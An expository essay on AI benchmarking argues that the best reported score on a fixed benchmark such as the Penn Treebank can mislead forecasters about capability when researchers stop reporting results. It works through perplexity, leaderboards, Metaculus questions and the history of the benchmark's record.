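# Measuring AI progress with a fixed benchmark: how a benchmark's popularity can hide the capability trend

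## Benchmarks, perplexity and forecast questions

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Because researchers run their models on the same items and publish the scores, readers can compare models that different groups built in different years. Forecasters track the best published score on a benchmark over time, treat it as a measure of how fast the field is moving, and ask what it will be on a future date. One benchmark they have used is the Penn Treebank, a body of text from the early 1990s that researchers later used to evaluate language models.

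### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2025) uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a sensible model gives "blue" or "green" a fair chance and "refrigerator" almost none. Such probabilities help a speech recogniser choose "back soonish" over "bassoon dish". The simplest language models, n-gram models, get their probabilities by counting. A 5-gram model's probabilities are based on how often each word followed the previous four in a large body of text. Large language models use neural networks instead, but their developers also train them to predict words.

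According to Jurafsky and Martin, the best way to compare two models is to build each into an application and see which application does better. That is often very expensive, so researchers use a proxy for application performance that they can compute from the model alone, and the standard one is perplexity.

The calculation runs through a test text word by word. At each position it takes the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and converts it into a surprise, measured in bits: the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability. A word with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/4 costs 2. Over a text of K words the average surprise is

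H = −(1/K) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is 2 to the power H. Lower is better.

Suppose the test text has four words, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, an average of 2.5, so the model's perplexity is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among 5.7 equally likely words. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have a perplexity of 10,000, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. If a second model doubled each of the four probabilities, its average would fall by one bit per word and its perplexity would halve, to about 2.8.

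Because perplexity is exponential in bits per word, a ten-point drop represents a larger gain when perplexity is already low. A drop from 140 to 130 saves about 0.11 bits per word, while a drop from 30 to 20 saves about 0.58. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that percentage reductions in perplexity can also mislead. A 20% cut in perplexity is a 4.8% cut in bits per word if the model started at 100, but only 3.6% if it started at 500.

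A perplexity also means little without the name of the test. Mikolov and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, with a standard correction for rare word sequences, and got 141.2 on the Penn Treebank. The same method gave 212 on a second newspaper task in the same paper. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports 67.6 for this method on a new test, which came with nearly 900 times as much training text as the Penn Treebank. Because the method was the same each time, the differences come from the text and the amount of training data, so language modellers needed everybody to use the same test and training data.

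The test text must also be new to the model. Jurafsky and Martin call for three separate bodies of text: a training set from which the model learns, a development set for trying out changes, and a test set for the final score. If test sentences get into the training set, which is known as contamination, the model gives them artificially high probabilities and the perplexity comes out too low. Even without contamination, a researcher who checks the test set after every change will start tuning the model to it, so Jurafsky and Martin advise running the test once or a very few times.

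### The Penn Treebank

Mitchell Marcus and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began the Penn Treebank in 1989 as a resource for studying grammar, and language modellers later settled on it as a benchmark. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the first three years of work, which US defence research agencies mostly funded. The team labelled more than 4.5 million words of American English with their parts of speech and marked the grammatical structure of over half of them (a diagram of a sentence's structure is called a tree, hence the name). A program made the first pass and human annotators corrected it. After a month's practice, annotators could correct part-of-speech labels at more than 3,000 words an hour. Correcting sentence structure was slower, at roughly 750 to 1,000 words an hour even after several months.

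The team hoped that researchers would use the collection to build statistical models of grammar, study how people speak, and compare parsers (programs that work out the structure of a sentence). They did not mention predicting the next word. By November 1992 the collection had 4.9 million labelled tokens (words and punctuation marks). About 3.1 million came from Dow Jones newswire stories, and the rest came from sources as varied as IBM manuals, scientific abstracts and government bulletins on canning vegetables. Researchers began using it at once, and in September 1993 Marcus wrote to one of the funders that about half of the papers at that summer's main workshop on large text collections had drawn on it.

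Language modellers used the Wall Street Journal part and ignored the grammatical labels. Mikolov and colleagues describe the split that became standard: sections 0 to 20 for training (930,000 tokens), sections 21 and 22 for development (74,000), and sections 23 and 24 for the test (82,000). The vocabulary holds 10,000 words, and a single "unknown word" marker replaces every other word. The version in common use, which NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public page of results, credits to Mikolov's group, also has no capital letters or punctuation and replaces every number with the letter N, so models learn to predict "N years ago" instead of "375 years ago".

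This text was a good benchmark mostly because everyone prepared it in the same way. Mikolov and colleagues remark that numerous researchers had used exactly the same training, development and test data and the same vocabulary, which was quite rare in the field. Other groups sent them results, so they could compare more than a dozen techniques directly and then combine them into one predictor. However, for their first combination they tuned the weight of each technique on the test set, because they lacked some groups' results on the development set. They argued that the two sets were so similar that this made no real difference.

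By 2013 the Penn Treebank looked small, and Chelba and colleagues offered a benchmark of about 0.8 billion words to measure progress at a larger scale. They argued that fields advance when methods are measurable and reproducible and newcomers can join easily. But they shuffled the order of the sentences, and they warned that this made the benchmark useless for testing models whose strength is remembering earlier sentences. A breakthrough in that ability could therefore have left scores unchanged.

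### Leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on one benchmark. NLP-progress's leaderboard for the Penn Treebank lists each model's perplexity on the development and test sets, its size, the paper that reported the result and a link to the code. A model appears in the table only if someone ran it on the benchmark, published the score and added it to the table.

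"State of the art" means the best result so far, which in practice is the top of such a table on a given date. Mikolov and colleagues used the phrase this way in 2011, when they announced a perplexity of 79.4, compared with 96 in their earlier paper. A model is state of the art only on a particular benchmark, so the tables don't show which language model is best overall. On NLP-progress, a version of Transformer-XL, a neural network from 2018, leads the table for the One Billion Word Benchmark. A much smaller version ranks sixteenth of nineteen on the Penn Treebank, and a third model leads on WikiText-103, a test built from Wikipedia text.

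The ranking and the best score also depend on whether dynamic evaluation is allowed. Some entries use this technique, which keeps adjusting the model to the test text as the model processes it. The top network in the Penn Treebank table is listed both with and without dynamic evaluation, and its two perplexities differ by five points.

### Forecast questions

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people forecast events and receive scores for their accuracy. Any user can propose a question, which moderators review and edit. A numerical question specifies a quantity, a date and usually a source, such as the lowest perplexity on a particular leaderboard on 1 January of a given year. The writer also sets a range of possible answers. If the ends of the range are open, forecasters can put some probability on values outside it, and the actual result can fall outside it.

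Metaculus forecasters enter a probability distribution, which they can revise until the closing date. The platform combines the entries into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In one question, *What will the community median's Brier score (at closing time) be*, 40 forecasters predicted the platform's own accuracy when there are 300 predictors per question. Their median was 0.098, with quartiles of about 0.082 and 0.118 (a Brier score measures the error of probability forecasts). A community prediction can be based on few forecasts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which collected 259 questions, found that a quarter of the way through their life, questions typically had 39 predictions, and only 12 in the platform's separate AI section.

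Resolving a question means deciding its outcome. Only the platform's administrators can do this, and they follow the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The criteria override any conflicting background text about why the question matters. If a named source is no longer in use, the administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question forbids it.

Some questions end without an answer, and their forecasters receive no score. A question resolves as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because the expected data source has vanished. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them, which might happen if a benchmark's maintainers changed the scoring rule halfway through. Annulment has existed only since April 2023, and before that "ambiguous" covered both situations. The Brier score question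 resolved as ambiguous, so its 40 forecasters received no scores. Neither outcome obviously covers a leaderboard that stays online while researchers lose interest in it. The source still exists and the criteria still apply, so the question would ordinarily resolve to the old record still listed there.

Metaculus' advice to question writers still makes leaderboards attractive. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and warn that moderators will normally reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Metaculus also asks writers to apply the political scientist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively that the event had or hadn't happened. One of its examples of a question that struggles to pass is whether an AI will show a goal that its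 creators did not supply. For such topics, it suggests asking several narrow, checkable questions instead of a broad one. It also advises writers to plan for a source that stops publishing, but a source that keeps publishing the same old number is a less obvious problem.

Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a particular source will report from questions about the truth, for which the source is only an acceptable approximation, and admits that writers often leave it unclear which they mean. This ambiguity is a serious problem for benchmark questions. Forecasters mostly want to know about capability, meaning what a model can do, whether or not anyone has measured it. A direct question about capability is too vague for even a clairvoyant to resolve, so they have to ask about something countable. The record on a fixed benchmark looked objective because it was a public number, with a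 date and a paper behind it, that anyone could quickly look up. But the record changes only when someone runs a better model on the benchmark, publishes the result and has it counted. A health agency that counts deaths will normally go on counting them, whereas no researcher has a duty to run next year's best model on the Penn Treebank. A forecast of the record is therefore partly a forecast of which benchmarks researchers will still be using, and a forecaster who is right about capability can be wrong about the record.

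## The best score reported and the best score attainable

Any benchmark with a public record has two best scores. The attainable score is the best score that any existing model would get if run under the benchmark's rules. The reported record is the best published score that the record-keeper has counted. On a perplexity benchmark, where lower is better, the reported record can be equal to or higher than the attainable score, but it can be lower only if something is wrong with the published result.

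The argument that a record can hide the trend in capability has four premises:

1. Forecasters want to know about capability, and on any one benchmark the attainable score is the closest number to it.
2. Nobody can look up the attainable score, so forecast questions resolve to the reported record.
3. The record improves only when a better model gets through several steps, from someone running it on the benchmark to someone entering its score in a table.
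4. Whether a model gets through depends partly on things other than its quality, such as cost, the rules and how much researchers still care about the benchmark.

If these premises are right, the best reported score can stay flat while the best attainable score improves. The first three are hard to dispute. A critic can accept the fourth and still argue that reporting follows quality closely enough for a flat record to be informative. The argument also establishes only that the record *can* mislead, so how much this matters in practice depends on the numbers.

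### From a model to a record

A model counts towards the best attainable score as soon as it exists, even if its developer keeps it private. Four more things must happen before it can change the best reported score.

A score can be reported only if somebody runs the model on the benchmark. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies benchmarks, told Tech Brew (2025) that getting one to work can take months and a great deal of computing power. She was explaining why developers stay with benchmarks they have already set up, so the effort of setting up a new one helps keep an established benchmark in use for a while. Once a laboratory has switched to newer tests, though, the effort of running the old benchmark makes it less likely to go back.

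The score also depends on who runs the test. Google's paper on its Gemini models reported 71.8% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, while outside researchers got 65.22%, according to *GardenBench* (2026). For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The attainable score is therefore slightly uncertain even in principle, because a more skilful set-up might get a higher score from the same model.

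The result then has to be published. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* that companies decide when to announce benchmark scores, typically when they release a new model. Outsiders usually can't tell why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) marks many table entries "not reported" and lists possible reasons: the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or thought it did not apply.

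A result also has to meet the rules to count. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021) counted only models "not trained on extra data". That condition excludes a large language model trained on much of the web, however well it predicts the test text. Versions of a benchmark can also differ. *What's up with PTB*, a discussion on the hosting site Hugging Face, concerns a copy of the Penn Treebank that joins each portion into one very long text. Models that can take in only a short stretch at a time usually get worse perplexities on it, so their scores are not comparable with those from a copy divided into sentences.

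Finally, the record-keeper has to enter the score. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Papers With Code, long the largest public collection of benchmark results, held only about a third of record-setting results. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) also counted 80 whole leaderboards missing from the site.

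The reporting chance is the probability that a frontier model's result is produced, published, allowed under the rules and entered by the record-keeper before a question's deadline. It can be low even if no single step is a serious obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone runs a frontier model on the benchmark with probability 0.5, and that the result is then published with probability 0.8, allowed under the rules with probability 0.5, and entered by the record-keeper with probability 0.5. The reporting chance is the product of these, 0.1.

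### A worked example

In this invented example, forecasters must predict the lowest perplexity that will have been reported four years from now. The starting record is 20.5, which is also the standing record on the Penn Treebank. In four years, the attainable perplexity will be 10 under fast progress and 12 under slow progress. Measured in bits per word, the improvement is about a third larger under fast progress. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume that either somebody reports the attainable perplexity or the old record stands.

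With a reporting chance of 0.1, the expected record under fast progress is

0.9 × 20.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 19.45

and under slow progress it is 0.9 × 20.5 + 0.1 × 12 = 19.65. The speed of progress, which is what the forecaster cares about, moves the expected record by 0.2. If progress is fast but the reporting chance is 0.5, the expected record is 15.25, so a change in researchers' habits moves it by 4.2, or 21 times as much.

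| Reporting chance | Expected record, fast progress | Expected record, slow progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.45 | 19.65 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 15.25 | 16.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.05 | 12.85 | 1.8 |

The expected rise in the record is the reporting chance multiplied by the gap between the old record and the attainable score. At a reporting chance of 0.1, only a tenth of any change in the attainable score shows up in the expected record. A change in the reporting chance is multiplied by the whole gap, which is 10.5 points under fast progress. An error of two percentage points in the reporting chance therefore shifts the expected record about as much as the whole difference between fast and slow progress does. Because progress widens the gap, the reporting chance matters more as capability advances.

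Expected values also hide the shape of the forecast. In this example, the record will be 20.5, 10 or 12, never 19.45. Whenever the reporting chance is below one half, the median forecast is 20.5 at either speed, so a platform that publishes medians would show the same number for both. Metaculus' *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021) is a real question of this type, about the Penn Treebank at the end of 2024. The median of 18 forecasters was 19.95 and their upper quartile was 20.37, but their lower quartile was 12.66.

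The law of total variance makes it possible to say when reporting dominates a forecast. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are (it is the average squared distance from the mean). The law splits it into the spread that would remain, on average, once the forecaster knew the answer to some other question, and the spread that comes from not knowing that answer. Here the other question is whether anyone will report a frontier result. Write p for the reporting chance, σ² for the variance of the attainable score, and g for the gap between the old record and the average attainable score. If p is the same at every speed of progress, then

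variance of the record = p × σ² + p × (1 − p) × g²

The first term is uncertainty about capability, which counts only when somebody reports a result. The second is uncertainty about whether anyone will report one. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, the average attainable score is 11, so g is 9.5 and σ² is 1. At a reporting chance of 0.1, the capability term is 0.1 and the reporting term is about 8.1, so nearly 99% of the uncertainty is about whether a result will appear. A forecaster who learned only which speed was right would reduce the variance from 8.22 to 8.21.

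Comparing the two terms shows that reporting dominates when the chance of silence, 1 − p, is larger than σ²/g². In the example that threshold is about 1.1%, so the reporting chance would have to be nearly 99% before the forecast was mainly about capability. The threshold rises when forecasters disagree more about capability. If the attainable score might equally well be 5 or 17, σ² is 36 and the threshold is about 40%. On a benchmark that most laboratories still use, such a forecast would be largely about capability. Reporting dominates most on a neglected benchmark where everyone expects the attainable score to be far better than the record.

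In principle, forecasters could predict a benchmark's popularity separately and combine that with a forecast of capability. Tamay (2020) tried something similar on Metaculus, asking 30 forecasters about 2022 in *Which language modelling benchmark will be most popular*, but the question resolved as ambiguous.

### What an unchanged record teaches

Suppose the four years have passed and the record is still 20.5. Whether this should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of no new record under fast progress divided by its probability under slow progress. In the example both probabilities are 0.9, so the ratio is 1, and someone who started out thinking the two speeds equally likely should still think so.

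A flat record is good evidence that progress has stopped if everybody uses the benchmark, but almost no evidence if few people do. If no model could beat 20.5, the probability of seeing no new record would be 1, compared with 0.9 under fast progress. The ratio is 1.11 in favour of no progress, which raises the probability of no progress from 50% to about 53%. If the benchmark had been popular enough for the reporting chance to be 0.9, the probability of seeing no new record under fast progress would have been only 0.1. The ratio would then have been 10, and the probability of no progress would have risen from 50% to 91%.

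So far we have assumed that a score is equally likely to be reported whether progress is fast or slow. The strongest objection is that laboratories drop a benchmark when their models have become too good for it, so the missing scores are themselves a sign of progress. This objection has some merit. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a life cycle in which researchers largely stop paying attention to a benchmark once they consider its task solved. Agarwal and Jain found a recent case in their survey, where none of the four frontier developers reported a score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best published scores in the survey, 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, belonged to Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. A reader who took those scores as the state of the art would put Sarvam-105B ahead of GPT-5.6. But on GPQA Diamond,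 a harder test for which both developers published scores, Sarvam-105B got 78.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.1.

In the example, suppose silence has a probability of 0.9 under fast progress and 0.6 under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so silence is now weak evidence of fast progress. Even odds become 3 to 2, which raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 60%. Someone who began at 20% would move to about 27%.

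The same assumption makes the record a worse proxy. Under fast progress the expected record is still 19.45, while under slow progress it is 0.6 × 20.5 + 0.4 × 12 = 17.1. Lower perplexity is better, so the record is better, on average, in the world where capability improved less. A forecaster who became convinced that progress was fast would have to predict a *higher* perplexity, and anyone who read the record in the usual way would draw the wrong conclusion. The critic is right that silence can be informative, but that does not support using the record to measure progress.

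Using silence as evidence also requires the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, and we can't estimate them from the flat curve. Silence could even be evidence of slow progress, because researchers like to publish improvements and may have fewer to publish when progress is slow. If silence had a probability of 0.6 under fast progress and 0.9 under slow, the likelihood ratio would be two-thirds, and silence would lower the probability of fast progress from 50% to 40%. Benchmarks also lose users for reasons unrelated to how good the models are, such as the inconvenient metrics and tedious set-ups that Dehghani and colleagues mention. In Agarwal and Jain's survey, ten of the twelve organisations that the Indian government supports had published no standardised scores in the areas covered. That gives little reason to think their models had become too good for the tests, and Agarwal and Jain decline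 to conclude that the models are bad.

The best way to estimate the two probabilities would be to collect past benchmarks on which laboratories stopped reporting scores but someone later ran the models of the time. One could then count how often reporting had stopped after fast progress and how often after slow progress. Without that collection, the usual approach is to look at the same laboratories' scores on other benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond. But those scores then provide most of the evidence, and the missing scores add little.

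Quiet years also shouldn't each count as new evidence, because once laboratories stop routinely running a benchmark, the later quiet years follow from that one decision. Raising 1.5 to the fourth power for four quiet years gives odds of about 5 to 1, but that calculation treats the years as independent.

### Scores that are not missing at random

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason they are missing. Data are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to the quantities under study. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model's answers being lost because of slow connections or request limits. Data are missing at random if their absence depends only on things the analyst can see. Scores would be missing at random if companies published less often than universities but, within each group, publication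 had nothing to do with the score. Data are missing *not* at random if their absence depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything visible. This happens when a laboratory withholds an embarrassing score, or stops running a test because it has become too easy for its models.

When silence was equally likely under fast and slow progress, whether the score was missing didn't depend on its value. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 it did, so the score was missing not at random. In many statistical problems the first situation is harmless, because the average of the remaining data is still right on average. But a record is a minimum, so losing results can make it worse but never better. Take five models with perplexities of 10, 14, 16, 18 and 22. Their average is 16 and the best is 10. If one result goes missing at random, the expected average of the other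 four is still 16, but the expected best is 10.8, because one time in five the missing model is the best one.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes two main approaches to missing benchmark scores in earlier work: discarding the incomplete data and ignoring some of the tasks. This is reasonable in some cases. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) dropped 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard because their results were incomplete, after finding no relationship between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance. However, such a check misses models that laboratories never submit, because those models have no row on the leaderboard.

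Most pairs of models and benchmarks have no reported result. Reuel and colleagues' collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or about 3.7 million possible pairs, and its roughly 102,000 results can fill at most 3% of them. Many of the empty pairs make no sense, such as a text-only model on an image test, but researchers' choices must account for many others. Of the pairs with a result, 98.2% have results from only one party, so there is rarely a second source if that party stops reporting.

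More elaborate methods estimate a model's ability from its results on some tests, then account for its missing scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for two successive versions of one leaderboard. It assumes that once a model's underlying abilities are known, knowing which scores are missing gives no further information about its scores. The paper acknowledges that having models that appear in both versions helps, but that the results could still be biased if whether a score is missing depends on what it would have been. Correcting for that would require an explicit model of why scores go missing, which the paper leaves to future work. A forecaster tracking a single record would need such a model to supply the 0.9 and the 0.6.

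### Goodhart's law, leakage and validity

Underreporting is easy to confuse with the problem described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to optimise it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an example from Meta, whose former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the results for the Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Optimisation can also distort scores without dishonesty. Ott and colleagues warn that on a nearly exhausted benchmark, further gains increasingly come from tuning to that benchmark's peculiarities. Such optimisation makes scores look better than the underlying capability, whereas underreporting makes the record look worse than the attainable score. Optimisation happens when researchers care about a benchmark and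 underreporting when they stop caring, so the same benchmark can suffer from the first problem while it is popular and from the second afterwards.

Leakage, which occurs when test items end up in the training data, also makes scores look too good. Unlike Goodhart's law, it can happen by accident, when a developer collects web text that includes the test. If the rules forbid training on the test and nobody notices the breach, leakage can even push the reported record above the attainable score.

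A test has poor validity if it measures something other than the skill of interest. Ott and colleagues note that some language models got above-human scores by recognising quirks in the test sets, an ability that did not carry over to other data. Perplexity also has a validity problem, because a model's skill at predicting newspaper text does not directly show whether it can write software or plan an experiment.

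The reporting problem is separate from the other three faults. If an independent laboratory ran every existing model on the benchmark on the day of the deadline, under the rules, and published all the scores, the reported record would equal the attainable score. Models tuned to the test would still score too well, undetected leaks would still lower perplexities, and a test of the wrong skill would still measure the wrong skill. Conversely, a new test with secret items that measured exactly the right skill would have none of these three faults, but if no laboratory ran it, its record would give no information about progress.

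The WikiText-103 question requires that models not train on extra data. This reduces the risk of leakage and makes methods easier to compare, but it also keeps the strongest language models out of the record, because their developers train them on as much text as they can get.

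## What the Penn Treebank record shows

The rule about extra training data also splits the Penn Treebank record across two tables. On NLP-progress, the best word-level perplexity is 42.9, from a small network trained only on the benchmark's own training text. On OpenCodePapers, a public copy of the Papers With Code tables, the best is 20.5, from GPT-3, a general model that OpenAI trained on a vast amount of other text. Because each table omits the other's best result, a reader would conclude from the first that progress was slow after 2019, and from the second that it made one huge jump in 2020 and then stopped.

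### Networks that saw only the benchmark's text

Between 2014 and 2019 the leading systems were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory of it forward. The Penn Treebank has fewer than a million words of training text, so a large network can easily memorise them instead of learning patterns that also hold in the test. Regularisation is any method that prevents this. One such method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training, but it had worked badly on LSTMs because the noise built up from word to word and damaged the memory. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, solved this by applying dropout only to the connections that don't carry the memory forward. Their network without dropout scored 114.5, a medium-sized one with dropout scored 82.7, and a large one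 with dropout scored 78.4.

None of these scores was the best at the time. Mikolov and colleagues had already reached 79.4 in 2011 by combining techniques. Zaremba and colleagues list a 2012 combination at 72.9, which they beat by averaging the predictions of several networks. Averaging 38 large networks gave 68.7. So even in 2014, the record depended on whether combinations counted.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached a perplexity of 57.3 with a single network that had about a third as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the large network of 2014. They regularised the memory connections too by removing some of them for a whole stretch of text, instead of adding fresh noise at every word.

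Much of the progress in these years came from training the same kind of network better. *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) proposed a design in which the current word and the memory adjust each other several times before the usual LSTM step. The new design scored 50.1, and an ordinary LSTM, also tuned for comparison, scored 54.1. Measured in bits per word, the ordinary LSTM achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from 78.4 to 50.1.

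### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation adjusts a network's parameters during the test. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) cut the text into five-word segments. The model predicts the first segment and is scored on it. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that segment more probable, and the adjusted model predicts the next one. The program also moves the parameters slightly back towards their original values, so old adjustments fade. Dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of their copy of Merity and colleagues' network from 57.7 to 51.1, and that of the Mogrifier LSTM from 50.1 to 44.8.

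Each word affects the parameters only after the model has been scored on it, so the method differs from training on the test, though it may look similar. Krause and colleagues point out that this order makes the resulting probabilities valid. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) says the method also allows a fairer comparison with compression programs, which have no separate training and test sets and predict all their data once.

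With dynamic evaluation, however, the score also depends on how repetitive the test text is. The method reduced the loss by about 0.18 bits per word on the Penn Treebank, but by 0.58 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Krause and colleagues suggest that it exploits words and phrases that recur within articles and across them when the articles are kept in their original order.

OpenCodePapers lists 44.9 as the Mogrifier LSTM's test score, but that is its score on the development set. The table has swapped the two columns. The error is tiny here, but a forecast question that relied on the table would have been resolved with the wrong score.

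### Models trained on outside text

In February 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank zero-shot, meaning without training it on the benchmark. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports results for four sizes of the model, all trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The sizes ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and scored, from smallest to largest, 65.85, 47.33, 40.31 and 35.76. The two largest beat the previous record of 46.54, while the smallest did worse than a well-tuned LSTM.

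Two months later, Wang, Li and Smola (2019), in *Language Models with Transformers*, reported 31.34 for a model that OpenCodePapers lists as BERT-Large-CAS. They started from BERT, a model already trained on books and Wikipedia. They used an automated search to add LSTM layers and choose which parts to retrain, then trained the result on the Penn Treebank. The next subsection explains why this score is not comparable with the others.

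GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a zero-shot perplexity of 20.50 and calls it a new state of the art by 15 points. That margin is correct if the previous record was GPT-2's 35.76. The margin over BERT-Large-CAS was about 11 points, so OpenAI evidently did not count that result.

| Date | System | Outside text | Dynamic evaluation | Perplexity | Bits per word |
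|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2014 | Medium LSTM with dropout | No | No | 82.7 | 6.37 |
| Aug 2017 | Merity and colleagues' LSTM | No | No | 57.3 | 5.84 |
| Sept 2017 | Similar LSTM, adapting during the test | No | Yes | 51.1 | 5.68 |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | Yes | No | 35.76 | 5.16 |
| Sept 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | No | Yes | 44.8 | 5.49 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Yes | No | 20.5 | 4.36 |

GPT-3's loss was about 1.13 bits per word lower than the Mogrifier LSTM's, whether the Mogrifier's perplexity is taken as 44.8 or the misprinted 44.9. On a geometric average, GPT-3 gave the correct word 2.2 times as much probability. Over the five years from the medium LSTM of 2014 to the Mogrifier, the loss had fallen by 0.88 bits per word. The two gains differ in kind, because GPT-3 had about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Mogrifier and learned from far more text.

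### Scoring a model that predicts word fragments

GPT-2 and BERT do not predict whole words. Their vocabularies consist of common words and fragments, from which they can build rarer words. To get a word's probability, one multiplies the probabilities of its fragments in order, which amounts to adding up their surprises in bits. The word-level perplexity is then

2 to the power (total bits over the whole text ÷ number of words)

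Suppose a model splits a four-word text into five fragments, and the total surprise is 20 bits. That is 4 bits per fragment, a perplexity of 16, or 5 bits per word, a perplexity of 32. The predictions are the same, but dividing by the number of fragments makes the score look twice as good.

Radford and colleagues calculated perplexity per word, so GPT-2's 35.76 is comparable with the LSTMs' scores. The GPT-3 paper compares its 20.5 directly with GPT-2's score on the same test, so 20.5 should be a word-level figure too. Wang and colleagues reported perplexity per word fragment. When they retrained an existing LSTM with BERT's vocabulary, it scored 38.04, compared with the 54.44 that NLP-progress lists for the word-level version. They think the change of vocabulary probably explains the improvement.

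Their LSTM allows a conversion to word-level perplexity. If its total surprise on the test set was the same with the new vocabulary, the test set has about 1.1 fragments per word, and BERT-Large-CAS's 31.34 becomes about 44. That would put it behind GPT-2 and roughly level with the Mogrifier LSTM. The estimate is crude because the new vocabulary may have changed how well the LSTM predicts, but BERT-Large-CAS's second place on OpenCodePapers is probably a mistake.

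The way the text was prepared also makes the benchmark harder for general models. Its small vocabulary leaves many unknown words, as Merity and colleagues note, and each is replaced with a marker. A network trained on the benchmark encounters this marker constantly and learns where to expect it, but the marker appeared only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. GPT-2 also assigns some probability to the many words that can never appear in the test, while a network trained on the benchmark predicts only words from the permitted list.

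Radford and colleagues reduced the handicap with small reversible programs that undo artefacts such as detached punctuation. These programs improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points across their tests, so a group that ran the same model without them would have reported a noticeably worse score.

### One benchmark, several records

Sorting the comparable scores by rule gives at least three records, with very different histories.

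| Rules | Best at the end of 2019 | Best since then | Gain in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark text only, one network, fixed parameters | 50.1 | 47.9 (2022) | 0.06 |
| Benchmark text only, dynamic evaluation | 44.8 | 42.9 (2022) | 0.06 |
| Outside text allowed, fixed parameters | 35.76 | 20.5 (2020) | 0.80 |

*Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022) is the source of both 2022 scores. It announced a new state of the art two and a half years after GPT-3 had reached a perplexity less than half as high. The claim is correct for models trained on the benchmark alone. Even among those models, the record depends on which results are compared, since NLP-progress lists an average of five networks from 2018 at 47.17, slightly better than Melis's single network without dynamic evaluation.

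The older scores also understated what the older designs could do. When Melis retrained the Mogrifier LSTM with an improved training objective, its score with dynamic evaluation improved from 45.0 to 43.3, in half as many passes through the training text. Neither leaderboard has an entry that clearly combines outside text with dynamic evaluation. Wang and colleagues left dynamic evaluation out because they wanted to compare designs, and said it would probably have improved all their models. The attainable score was therefore probably better than the reported record even while researchers were actively using the benchmark. The gain from dynamic evaluation might have been modest, because Melis notes that Transformers, the family that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, already adapt well to earlier text without changing their parameters.

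The records also measure different things. A record without outside text measures how much a model can learn from 930,000 words. Melis and colleagues defend this as a research aim on the grounds that experiments on small datasets are quick, hardware matters less, and differences in how well designs generalise are easier to see. They also believed that scaling up alone would not solve the problem of generalisation. Forecasters who want to know what the best existing models can do need the record that allows outside text, which has not changed since May 2020.

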